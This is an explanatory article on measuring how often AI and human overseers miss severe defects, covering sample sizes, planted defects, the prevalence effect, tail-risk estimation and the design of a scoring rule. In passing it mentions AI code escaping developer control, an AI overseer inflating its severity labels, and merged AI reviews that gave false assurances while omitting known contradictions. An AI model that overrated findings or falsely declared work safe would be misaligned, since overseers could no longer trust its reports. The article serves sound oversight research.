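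The miss rate may change as well. An overseer that is good at noticing wrong dates won't necessarily notice invented court cases, and one that checks each recommendation in a medical plan may not notice that a vital test is missing. NOHARM's omissions are a particular concern because most of the code-review evidence is about finding errors in existing code. An overseer of medical advice needs to be tested on many cases with missing actions, because its recall on programming bugs doesn't show how well it would catch them.

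## How many critical defects an experiment needs

The running example contains only two critical defects, and even MCR-Bench, with thousands of review tasks, has only about 50. Both are too few to show with 95% confidence that an overseer misses fewer than 5% of critical defects. That takes at least 59, and the overseer has to catch them all. Planting defects is the easiest way to reach that number, but people are more likely to notice a defect when defects are common, so a test full of planted ones can overstate how well a human overseer will do in ordinary work.

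### What a perfect record proves

Suppose an overseer misses each critical defect with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of catching all n critical defects in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on its miss rate is the value of p at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Critical defects, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
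|---|---|
| 2 (overseer B) | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For 20 or more defects, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation.

B could therefore miss three-quarters of critical defects in ordinary work and still catch both in the test. By the same reasoning, A, which missed both, has a miss rate of at least 22%. A could even be better than B at catching critical defects. If they were equally good and disagreed about two defects, B would be the one to catch both a quarter of the time.

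A zero-miss test is also hard on good overseers. One with a true miss rate of 1% would pass a 59-defect test only 55% of the time. Experimenters can allow a few misses if they use more defects, and factories have long used a formula for this. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, give it for an inspector who accepts a batch if at most c of n sampled items are defective. With misses in place of defective items, it becomes:

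chance of passing = Σ [n! ÷ (d!(n − d)!)] × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d), summed over d from 0 to c

When c is 0, this is (1 − p)ⁿ. If experimenters allow one miss, they need 93 critical defects to show a miss rate below 5%, and the overseer with a 1% miss rate passes 76% of the time. If they allow two, they need 124 defects, and the same overseer passes 87% of the time.

Maisano and colleagues warn that inspectors' mistakes make it harder to distinguish good batches from bad ones with such tests. In a test of an overseer, the mistakes come from whoever compares its reports with the list of defects. If that checker wrongly counts 5% of correct reports as misses, an overseer that found all 59 defects passes the zero-miss test only 5% of the time. A majority vote among three such checkers would raise this to 65% if their mistakes were independent.

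The calculation also assumes that the defects in the test are a fair sample of the ones the overseer will meet. Fifty-nine variations on ten bugs provide less evidence than 59 separate bugs. If the overseer always catches or always misses every version of a bug, there are only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26%.

### How noisy the weighted loss is

Weighted loss uses all the misses, so it might seem more reliable than a count of critical ones. In practice a few critical misses account for most of its random variation. To see this, treat the number of misses in each class as an independent Poisson variable, the usual model for counts of rare events. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, and multiplying a count by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight:

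variance of weighted loss = Σ (weight² × expected number of misses)

With the observed misses as estimates of the expected ones, the variances are:

A: 4 × 1² + 2 × 5² + 2 × 25² = 1,304

B: 24 × 1² + 2 × 5² + 0 × 25² = 74

Critical misses account for 1,250 of the 1,304 in the variance of A's loss, or 96%. The standard error is 36 for A's loss of 64 and about 9 for B's loss of 34. B's standard error is too low because it is calculated as if catching two critical defects out of two proved that B never misses one. Even with this underestimate, the 30-point gap between the overseers is smaller than its standard error, √(1,304 + 74) ≈ 37.

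Both overseers reviewed the same 100 outputs, so experimenters can compare them output by output, which often reduces the noise a lot. Here that comparison could reduce the standard error only to about 36, because most of the variance comes from two defects that A missed and B caught.

A heavier critical weight doesn't solve the problem either. If a critical miss weighs c, the gap is 2c − 20 and its standard error is √(128 + 2c²). As c grows, the gap approaches √2, or about 1.4, standard errors but never exceeds that, so no choice of weights can make two critical misses strong evidence. A's lead on the plain count of misses is 18, with a standard error of 5.8, so the experiment measures that difference much more reliably than the difference in critical misses, which matters more.

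If the miss rates stayed the same, the gap in weighted loss would reach twice its standard error with about 600 outputs, which would contain 12 critical defects. The experimenters would need about 1,200 outputs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Standard errors can also mislead when the counts are small. Factories that graded products with demerits traditionally set limits three standard deviations above and below the expected score. For A, the lower limit would be −44, even though a loss can't be negative. In 1999 Jones, Woodall and Conerly proposed calculating the limits from the exact distribution of a weighted sum of Poisson counts. The exact distribution shows how much A's loss depends on a few critical defects. If A misses an average of two critical defects per 100 outputs, then in 14% of repeat experiments it will miss none, usually because the outputs happen to contain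 none. Its loss will then be about 14, well below B's. In another 14% it will miss four or more, which alone will add at least 100 to its loss.

### Why the worst miss depends on the size of the test

The highest severity missed is even more sensitive to the number of outputs. It can only stay the same or rise as the overseer reviews more of them. If q is the share of outputs in which the overseer misses a critical defect, then:

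chance of at least one critical miss = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose critical defects occur in 2% of outputs. A misses all of them, so its q is 2%. D misses half, so its q is 1%.

| Outputs reviewed | Overseer A | Overseer D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

If one laboratory tests A on 10 outputs and another tests D on 500, A will probably have no critical misses and D will almost certainly have at least one. A would get the better score although it misses critical defects twice as often, and a gate on critical misses has the same fault.

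Small samples can miss harmful answers that an AI model gives only rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Judged only by their most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Llama looked safer than Qwen with fewer samples, but the order reversed after about 1,000 answers per request.

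To compare results from tests of different sizes, experimenters should use the critical miss rate and its upper bound. They can also convert the rate into the chance of a critical miss over a fixed number of outputs, such as 1,000. Average loss and CVaR each settle toward a fixed value as the test grows. But CVaR for the worst 5% uses only five of the 100 losses in the running example, so it is nearly as noisy as the maximum loss.

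### Planting critical defects and reweighting

If critical defects occur in 2% of outputs, an experiment that relies on naturally occurring ones needs about 2,950 outputs to get 59. If they occur in one output in 1,000, it needs 59,000. Planting defects can supply 59 critical ones in 59 outputs.

Experimenters then have to weight each class by its natural frequency. If half of the test outputs contain a critical defect, compared with 2% in ordinary work, they multiply each result on a critical defect by 1/25.

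The same arithmetic shows how to divide a limited number of outputs among the classes. The standard error is lowest when each class's share of the test is proportional to:

frequency in use × weight × √(miss rate × (1 − miss rate))

Suppose an overseer misses 10% of the defects in every class, so its expected loss is 0.22 per output. With the natural mix of 80 minor, 18 major and 2 critical defects, the standard error of that estimate is 0.13. With 36 minor, 41 major and 23 critical defects, it is 0.07. An experiment with the natural mix would need 3.7 times as many outputs to match that precision.

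Reweighting works only if experimenters know how common critical defects are. If experts search 100 ordinary outputs and find two, the true frequency could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The expected loss from missed critical defects is just as uncertain, however many defects the experimenters plant. They can still report the critical miss rate precisely and show the expected loss for a range of frequencies.

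Tests of AI overseers already commonly use planted defects, but these can be harder or easier to find than natural ones, and reweighting can't correct for that difference. CriticGPT's planted defects, for example, were harder to find. Experimenters probably can't avoid planting by estimating critical misses from minor ones, because a similar extrapolation failed for most models in ERRORQUAKE.

### The prevalence effect

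Planting also changes how often an overseer comes across a defect, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Specialists do the same at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half had cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening. The settings also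 differed in that the radiologists knew the second reading was an experiment, but people would presumably try at least as hard for apparently real patients.

An overseer with 88% recall in a test full of planted defects might thus have only 70% recall in use. The upper bound on the miss rate from a perfect record doesn't account for this drop. A person who catches all 59 defects in a test has shown a miss rate below 5% only for work in which defects are as common as in the test.

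Most of the effect seems to come from people becoming less willing to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change reliably. The shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

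Some of this shift is sensible, since a defect is less likely, given the same evidence, when defects are rare. It becomes a problem when the overseer raises its threshold further than the harm from a critical miss justifies. A test full of planted defects is also likely to overstate the false alarm rate. In the mammogram study, the false alarm rate was 27% in the experimental session and 20% in the hospital, though this difference could be due to chance.

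How often people find a target may depend on how rare its type is, not only on how rare targets are overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If the same is true of code review, planting many database-erasing commands won't show how well a person finds a rarer kind of critical defect.

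Planted targets can improve the performance that experimenters are trying to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained the letter, the students found it more often in the ordinary displays. In a second experiment, students searched for two letters, T and O. When every extra display contained the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other.

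Planting defects could also be useful outside experiments. Many countries require airports to project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage to train and monitor screeners. A company could keep planting defects in the work its human reviewers see, as long as somebody removes them afterwards. The benefit is uncertain, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

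### Whether AI overseers miss rare defects more often

There seems to be no published test of the prevalence effect in AI overseers. They may not share it, because an AI model can review each output in a fresh session, with no memory of how many earlier outputs had defects. It also shouldn't get bored. Dewis, Hout and colleagues attribute most of the misses in their study of 60 people to lapses of attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

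But an AI overseer could still pick up expectations about how common defects are. Its training data may have contained far more defects than ordinary work does, or it may review hundreds of files in one session and become less likely to flag defects after a long run of clean files. Its instructions may matter too. Agents in CR-Bench found more bugs when they were told that they had probably missed important ones.

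Experimenters could test this directly by hiding the same critical defects in two sets of outputs, one with defects in half of the outputs and one with defects in 1%. The second set would need 5,900 outputs to include 59 critical defects. At the 50 minutes per review that CriticGPT's contractors took, one person would need about 4,900 hours to review them. An AI overseer could work much faster, so the test may be practical for AI even though it is impractical for people. For a team of people and AI, human review time still limits the size of the test, and the best option is probably to insert defects gradually into real work, as Evans and colleagues did.

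### Estimating very rare failures

An AI overseer may miss a particular critical defect only once in 10,000 reviews. Measuring such a small chance by repeating the review is slow, because 500 reviews would probably contain no misses. Angell and colleagues developed a faster way to estimate the chance of harmful answers using importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then counts each occurrence for less. Researchers do the same when they plant defects and reweight the results.

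They first made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity as it wrote. They sampled answers from a version close enough to the original that both could produce the same harmful answers. Each harmful answer then counted according to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated chance of harm = average of [h × (chance under the original model ÷ chance under the unsafe model)]

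Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers and could estimate chances of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

Angell and colleagues tested models that answer questions, not overseers. To adapt the method, experimenters could make an overseer more lenient and treat a review that omits a known critical defect as the harmful answer. They would need access to the overseer's internal parameters, which the developers of the strongest models don't publish. The estimate would also apply only to the exact output under review. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering one request harmfully, but a 19% chance for one of 25 ordinary rewordings of it. An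 overseer's chance of missing a bug might also change if somebody renamed a few variables.

Extrapolation is a way to deal with this variety. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the chance that each request would produce a dangerous answer, then used the ten riskiest requests to predict the highest risk in a much larger set. They converted each chance p into a score:

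score = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest requests, the highest score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. If the highest risk is 0.1% among 100 requests and 1% among 1,000, extending the line gives 4.6% among 10,000 and 13% among 100,000.

The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. This accuracy is good enough to warn of a problem but not to certify that a critical miss is rarer than some strict limit. The forecasts depend heavily on the ten requests used, and they assume that later requests are of the same kind.

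Jones and colleagues didn't test overseers either. An equivalent experiment would estimate an overseer's chance of missing each of several hundred critical defects, then predict the highest chance among many thousands.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the chance of a catastrophe from a model's internal structure, without finding any examples of one. For example, if a catastrophe required 20 independent internal features to be active at once, and each had a 1 in 100 chance of being active, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰. The Center reported that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

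### Choosing what to test for CVaR

The method closest to a trial on overseers chooses which steps of a process to test. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies processes that an evaluator can restart from any step. Complete runs from the beginning rarely reach the situations that lead to the worst outcomes. The method therefore uses a small pilot test to estimate how much the uncertainty about each step affects CVaR, then divides the remaining tests among the steps in proportion to that effect.

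A small pilot can overlook a rare failure, and the method then assigns too few tests to the step that matters. In a simulation where every step was equally important, the basic method's mean squared error was four to five times that of testing all steps equally. A safer version bases half the allocation on how often the process reaches each step.

The researchers tried the safer version on AI models that chose an answer to a financial question and then reviewed it several times. With Phi-4-mini and six model calls per run, the safer version's mean squared error was 29% to 64% of that from complete runs using the same amount of compute. With Qwen3-4B and three calls per run, complete runs were more accurate. These experiments measured the quality of the final answer, so they don't show how well the method would estimate which defects on a list an overseer misses.

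Focusing on the worst cases didn't help in the financial reviews. Allocating tests to estimate the average worked as well or better, because failures there were often rarer than the worst 10% of runs that the CVaR covered. Bourigault and colleagues prove that, in this situation, CVaR depends only on the average. In terms of losses:

CVaR = average loss ÷ the worst fraction used

Overseer D, for example, has a loss on only 1% of outputs, so its worst 5% contains one miss and four zeros. Its CVaR is 0.25 ÷ 0.05 = 5.0, which is 20 times its average loss. Any two overseers that each miss defects in fewer than 5% of outputs will rank in the same order on CVaR as on average loss. Experimenters could separate the two scores by using the worst 1% or 0.1%, but they would then need 5,900 or 59,000 outputs to have 59 in the tail.

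## Designing an oversight experiment that scores by severity

Three oversight projects from 2025 recorded whether answers were right or wrong, but none labeled errors by severity. Researchers who want severity scores have to plan for them before the first review, starting by stating how people will use the work. Setting the rules early also stops anyone from choosing weights that favor a preferred overseer.

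### What existing experiments recorded

FindTheFlaws, by Recchia and colleagues, tests how well overseers spot and name errors. It includes medical questions that GPT-4 usually got wrong. On these, the best models reached an F1 of 0.94 for their verdicts and named the error a clinician had marked in 80% of the flawed solutions. A single clinician reached an F1 of 0.55 and named the marked error in 34%. The hardest set contained explanations of computer code that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The best model found what was wrong with 40% of these, and a human expert 26%.

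The experts who annotated the datasets described or located each error but did not rate its severity, though some of their work would still support severity labels. Recchia and colleagues report that two doctors reviewed 2,383 sentences in the surgery set, and that both objected to 598 of them and explained why. New raters could judge the harm from those explanations once they were told how the text would be used, such as to advise a junior doctor. The science and mathematics sets are less suitable because the test checks only for the first error in each solution, so an overseer that reports a worse one further down gets no credit. Nearly every planted error also leads to a wrong final answer, which leaves few minor defects for comparison.

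Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, compared ways for a weak AI judge to oversee stronger AI agents. An agent argued for either the right or the wrong answer to each of 100 school mathematics problems, and the judge gave the probability that the agent's answer was correct. The benchmark measures how much an agent gains by arguing for the truth:

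agent score difference = log(judge's belief in the true answer when an agent argues for it) − log(judge's belief in the false answer when an agent argues for it)

On a bounded version of this score, debate between two agents scored 1.37 to 1.42. A judge that heard no arguments scored 1.24, and a judge that could question a single agent scored 0.28 to 0.37.

A wrong answer to a school mathematics problem has no particular severity, so reweighting these results would not be useful. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose looking at the worst score as well as the average in future work, because a single piece of vulnerable code could let an AI system escape its developer's control. But the worst score comes from the question on which the agent gained least from telling the truth, which may not be the one where a mistake would do the most harm. To include harm, experimenters would have to assign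 a value to each answer, which the researchers say their framework allows.

The third project, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), tested people in two studies. In the first, 192 people answered two-choice questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with help from an AI model. Their final answers were 71% accurate, below the model's 75%. Showing them arguments for both answers did not improve accuracy overall, although it helped when the model was wrong. In the second study, 106 freelancers saw an AI model's answers to 48 questions and researched each one online for about 20 minutes. AI-written suggestions about what to research made no overall difference. Freelancers with and without the suggestions became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

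Raters could still judge how much harm a wrong answer to each of the legal and medical questions would do. The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so each freelancer faced about 12 errors, perhaps with too few critical ones for a reliable score. But the freelancers gave a probability for every answer, so the data could show whether they were more overconfident about the severe errors. *CR-Bench-v2* is easier to rescore because its bugs already have severity labels.

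### Setting the rules

Suppose overseers A and B will review scripts that an AI agent writes for a company's live customer database. Nobody reads the scripts after the overseer, and some of the data has no backup. Given this use, a command that deletes customer records is a critical defect, while an unclear variable name is minor.

The experimenters must also state what the overseers will see. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents. One AI model reviewed each document either without or with the conversation in which the developer had agreed on the design. It found 62% of the omitted decisions without the conversation and 95% with it. When the document contradicted a requirement that appeared only in the conversation, the model caught the contradiction in 1 of 423 cases without the conversation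 and 416 with it. If A and B will not see the company's data-retention rules, a breach of those rules tests the company's process more than it tests either overseer.

Next, at least three raters independently assign a severity class to every reference defect before any overseer reviews the scripts. Otherwise, an overseer's dramatic report could lead raters to rate a defect as more severe, or they could excuse a miss by calling the defect minor. Raters often differ by one class, so the experimenters need a rule for settling disagreements.

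Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, a study with a similar design. They replayed 300 medical cases in stages and asked AI systems to choose tests and treatments using only the information available at each stage. Three clinicians rated the potential harm of each decision in a sample on a scale from 0 to 3, without knowing which system had made it. They rated each decision by its most harmful part. The median rating counted unless the ratings differed by two or more levels, in which case a senior physician decided. Senior physicians also checked a random tenth of the remaining decisions to see whether the rule referred the right ones to them.

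These ratings revealed dangers that a score based on the final diagnosis would have missed. In the hospital cases, 55% of the AI systems' acceptable diagnoses came after at least one potentially unsafe decision. The study also shows the risk of leaving severity to an AI rater, because an AI judge rated 50% of all decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. Chen and colleagues therefore had the judge rate every decision and used the clinicians' ratings of a sample to correct the judge's rates.

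The experimenters then write down the severity weights, the penalty for a false alarm and any gate. Ranges are easier to defend than single numbers. For A and B, the penalty could be 1 for a minor miss, 5 for a major one, 10 to 100 for a critical one and 0 to 2 for a false alarm. The people who would be harmed by misses and those who would handle the false alarms should both help set these ranges.

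A gate also needs a precise condition. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, a 2026 study of AI-assisted social science, had three experts judge 280 research runs without knowing how each was produced. A run counts as a failure if the final approved output contains even one critical defect. If the human in charge notices a design flaw and refuses to approve the work, the run counts as a success. This condition suits a team of people and AI because it applies to the final output of the whole process. For A and B, the gate is that the overseer must miss no critical defects.

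Plans sometimes have to change during an experiment. Farrag's AI judges gave too much credit for false matches on the first 12 documents, so Farrag rewrote their instructions before they judged the other 35, and reported the two groups separately. A five-stage AI review did about 2 points better than a single reviewer on the first 12 documents and 11 points worse on the rest. The combined result alone would have hidden how unstable the comparison was.

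The last decision before the reviews is how many critical defects to include. Showing a miss rate below 5% takes at least 59, and they have to be separate defects because repeated reviews of the same few add little. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran AI code reviewers three times on each of eight cases. One reviewer found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. If all the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance only 1.7% of the time. But in 21 of 32 reviewer-case pairs, all three runs had the same result. When Kwon treated each case as one unit, the figure rose to 6.25%, which is not significant by the usual standard.

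### Running the reviews

A and B should review the same scripts in random order. Some of the scripts should have no known defects, so that an overseer that flags everything visibly raises false alarms. Whoever compares the reports with the list of defects should not know which overseer wrote which report.

The experimenters can test this checker as well. Farrag added sham defects, which were descriptions of flaws that the documents did not contain, and also planted findings that did match real defects. The AI judges credited 26 of 2,256 shams and recognized 3,362 of 3,384 planted findings. Those two rates allow a correction:

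corrected recall = (observed recall − sham rate) ÷ (recognition rate − sham rate)

With Farrag's judges, the formula would barely change B's recall of 74%. With a checker that credits 5% of shams and recognizes 95% of real matches, it would raise B's recall to 77% and A's from 92% to 97%. The formula assumes that the checker makes mistakes at the same rates on the overseers' own findings. It is no use with only two critical defects, so somebody should check those by hand.

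Many findings will match no defect on the list. In Farrag's experiment, a single reviewer reported an average of 23 findings per document, and more than 18 of them matched no planted defect, though some may have been real. Raters should judge whether these extra findings are correct and how severe they are, without seeing which overseer reported them. The experimenters can then count the wrong ones as false alarms and publish the correct ones in a separate list.

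If the overseer also proposes corrections, the experimenters should review the corrected work, because fixing one critical defect may introduce another. Chen and colleagues gave AI systems a detailed correction after their first serious error, and this resolved 74% of the errors, compared with 25% when the systems were told only to reconsider. But within two stages, a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared after 30% of the detailed corrections, compared with 20% of the instructions to reconsider.

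### A sample report on overseers A and B

The 100 outputs in the running example are too few for a good experiment, but enough to show what a report should contain. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, so each end taken alone is a 95% bound. The descriptions of the worst misses are invented.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor defects found | 76 of 80, or 95% (89–98%) | 56 of 80, or 70% (60–78%) |
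| Major defects found | 16 of 18, or 89% (69–98%) | 16 of 18, or 89% (69–98%) |
| Critical defects found | 0 of 2, or 0% (0–78%) | 2 of 2, or 100% (22–100%) |
| False alarms | 10 | 40 |
| Gate | Fail | Pass |
| Worst missed defect | A backup script deletes the customer records it should copy | An import script stops when it meets an empty file |

Describing the worst miss lets readers disagree with its label. A reader who knows the company keeps a second copy of those records may decide the backup error is only major.

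The total loss depends on the weights and on the cost of a false alarm. Each cell gives A's loss and then B's, with major misses at 5:

| Weight of a critical miss | False alarms cost 0 | Cost 0.5 | Cost 1 | Cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34, 34 | 39, 54 | 44, 74 | 54, 114 |
| 25 | 64, 34 | 69, 54 | 74, 74 | 84, 114 |
| 100 | 214, 34 | 219, 54 | 224, 74 | 234, 114 |

A wins or ties everywhere in the top row and B wins everywhere in the bottom row, so the agreed ranges don't determine which overseer is better overall.

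The frequency of critical defects matters as well. If they make up a share f of ordinary scripts and the other rates stay as they were in the test, B has the lower expected loss when:

critical weight × f > 0.2 + 0.3 × cost of a false alarm

If a false alarm has a weight of 1, the weight for a missed critical defect must exceed 25 when one script in 50 has a critical defect, and 500 when one in 1,000 does.

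Some conclusions don't depend on the weights. A finds more minor defects than B and raises fewer false alarms. Neither should be the last check on a script that could destroy the only copy of a company's data, since even B's interval includes a 78% miss rate for critical defects. Two defects are also too few to establish that B is better than A at finding critical ones.

Using both overseers may be better than choosing one. Together they miss at most four minor and two major defects in the test, and they raise at most 50 false alarms. With a critical weight of 25, their combined loss is no more than 14 + 50c, where c is the weight of a false alarm. That is lower than the loss of either overseer alone if c is below 1.25, not counting the effort of a second review. A second review can add considerable reading. When Farrag pooled three reviews by the same AI model, recall rose only from 50%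 to 54%, while the number of findings to read rose from 23 to about 69.

### Inflated severity labels

Experimenters should not weight an overseer's score by its own severity labels. Suppose A calls all 92 of its catches critical, and the experimenters use those labels for the defects it found and the raters' labels for the ones it missed. The catches then weigh 92 × 25 = 2,300 and the misses weigh 64. A's weighted recall rises from 71% to 97%, although it has found no more defects. The experimenters couldn't use A's labels for every defect even if they trusted them, because an overseer doesn't label the defects it misses.

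Overrating happens in practice, whether or not it is rewarded. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports on security flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. Independent security firms or Anthropic checked 1,752 findings that had been rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 were real flaws, but only 1,094 were high or critical, so almost a third of the real flaws had been overrated. The check could reveal only overrating because it left out findings with lower ratings.

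Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cites a more favorable figure from an Anthropic review, in which security contractors agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings on 198 findings, although it notes that the public doesn't know how often the model flagged sound code. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lets readers filter the findings by Claude's own severity rating or by that of the outside firm that checked them. An oversight experiment should also keep the overseer's ratings separate from the independent ones. The overseer's labels still matter when they determine which reports people read first, so the experimenters can publish the share of its "critical" labels that independent raters upheld. That share was 62% for the Mythos findings that eWeek describes.

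### Misses that come with an assurance

A severity score gives a miss the same weight whether the overseer said nothing about the defect or declared the work safe. Declaring it safe may be worse, because somebody may then skip a later check. Suppose a human reviewer normally catches 60% of the critical defects that an overseer misses, but only 20% after reading that the backup script is sound. The share that the reviewer also misses doubles from 40% to 80%, so the expected weight of a critical miss rises from 10 to 20. Later checking may not correct a false assurance, judging by the freelancers who grew more confident in wrong answers after 20 minutes of research.

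Scoring assurances is difficult. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) planted 16 contradictions in four long documents. In a contract, for example, one section capped a payment and a distant section removed the cap. Nine of the ten AI models tested found 62% to 79% of the contradictions when they read the whole document. When five copies of a model each read one part and their reviews were merged into one report, no model found more than about 26%. Some of the merged reports still approved the work with confidence. In one case, the agents' private notes described how the contract's clauses all favored the same side, but the final report mentioned none of the contract's four contradictions.

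Fukui tried to measure how often reports gave false assurance, but couldn't. Only 17% to 50% of the reports an AI judge flagged deserved it, depending on which of three sets of instructions the judge used. Searching for words such as "resolved" and "ready" also failed, because reviewers use them about harmless matters and sometimes in sentences that raise a defect. Checking whether a report named a planted contradiction was much more reliable, because the judge could compare the report with a fixed answer.

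Experimenters could also collect assurances through questions with fixed answers. After an overseer submits its review, they could ask it a question about each type of critical defect, such as "Can this script delete customer records?" The overseer would answer yes, no or not checked. A "no" about a script that can delete records would count as a false assurance, without a judge having to interpret its tone. The questions have to come after the review because they tell the overseer what to look for. Nobody seems to have tested this method, and the answers may differ from what the overseer would have written unprompted. Until somebody measures how much an assurance weakens later checks, experimenters should report the number of false assurances separately from the score instead of guessing a penalty.
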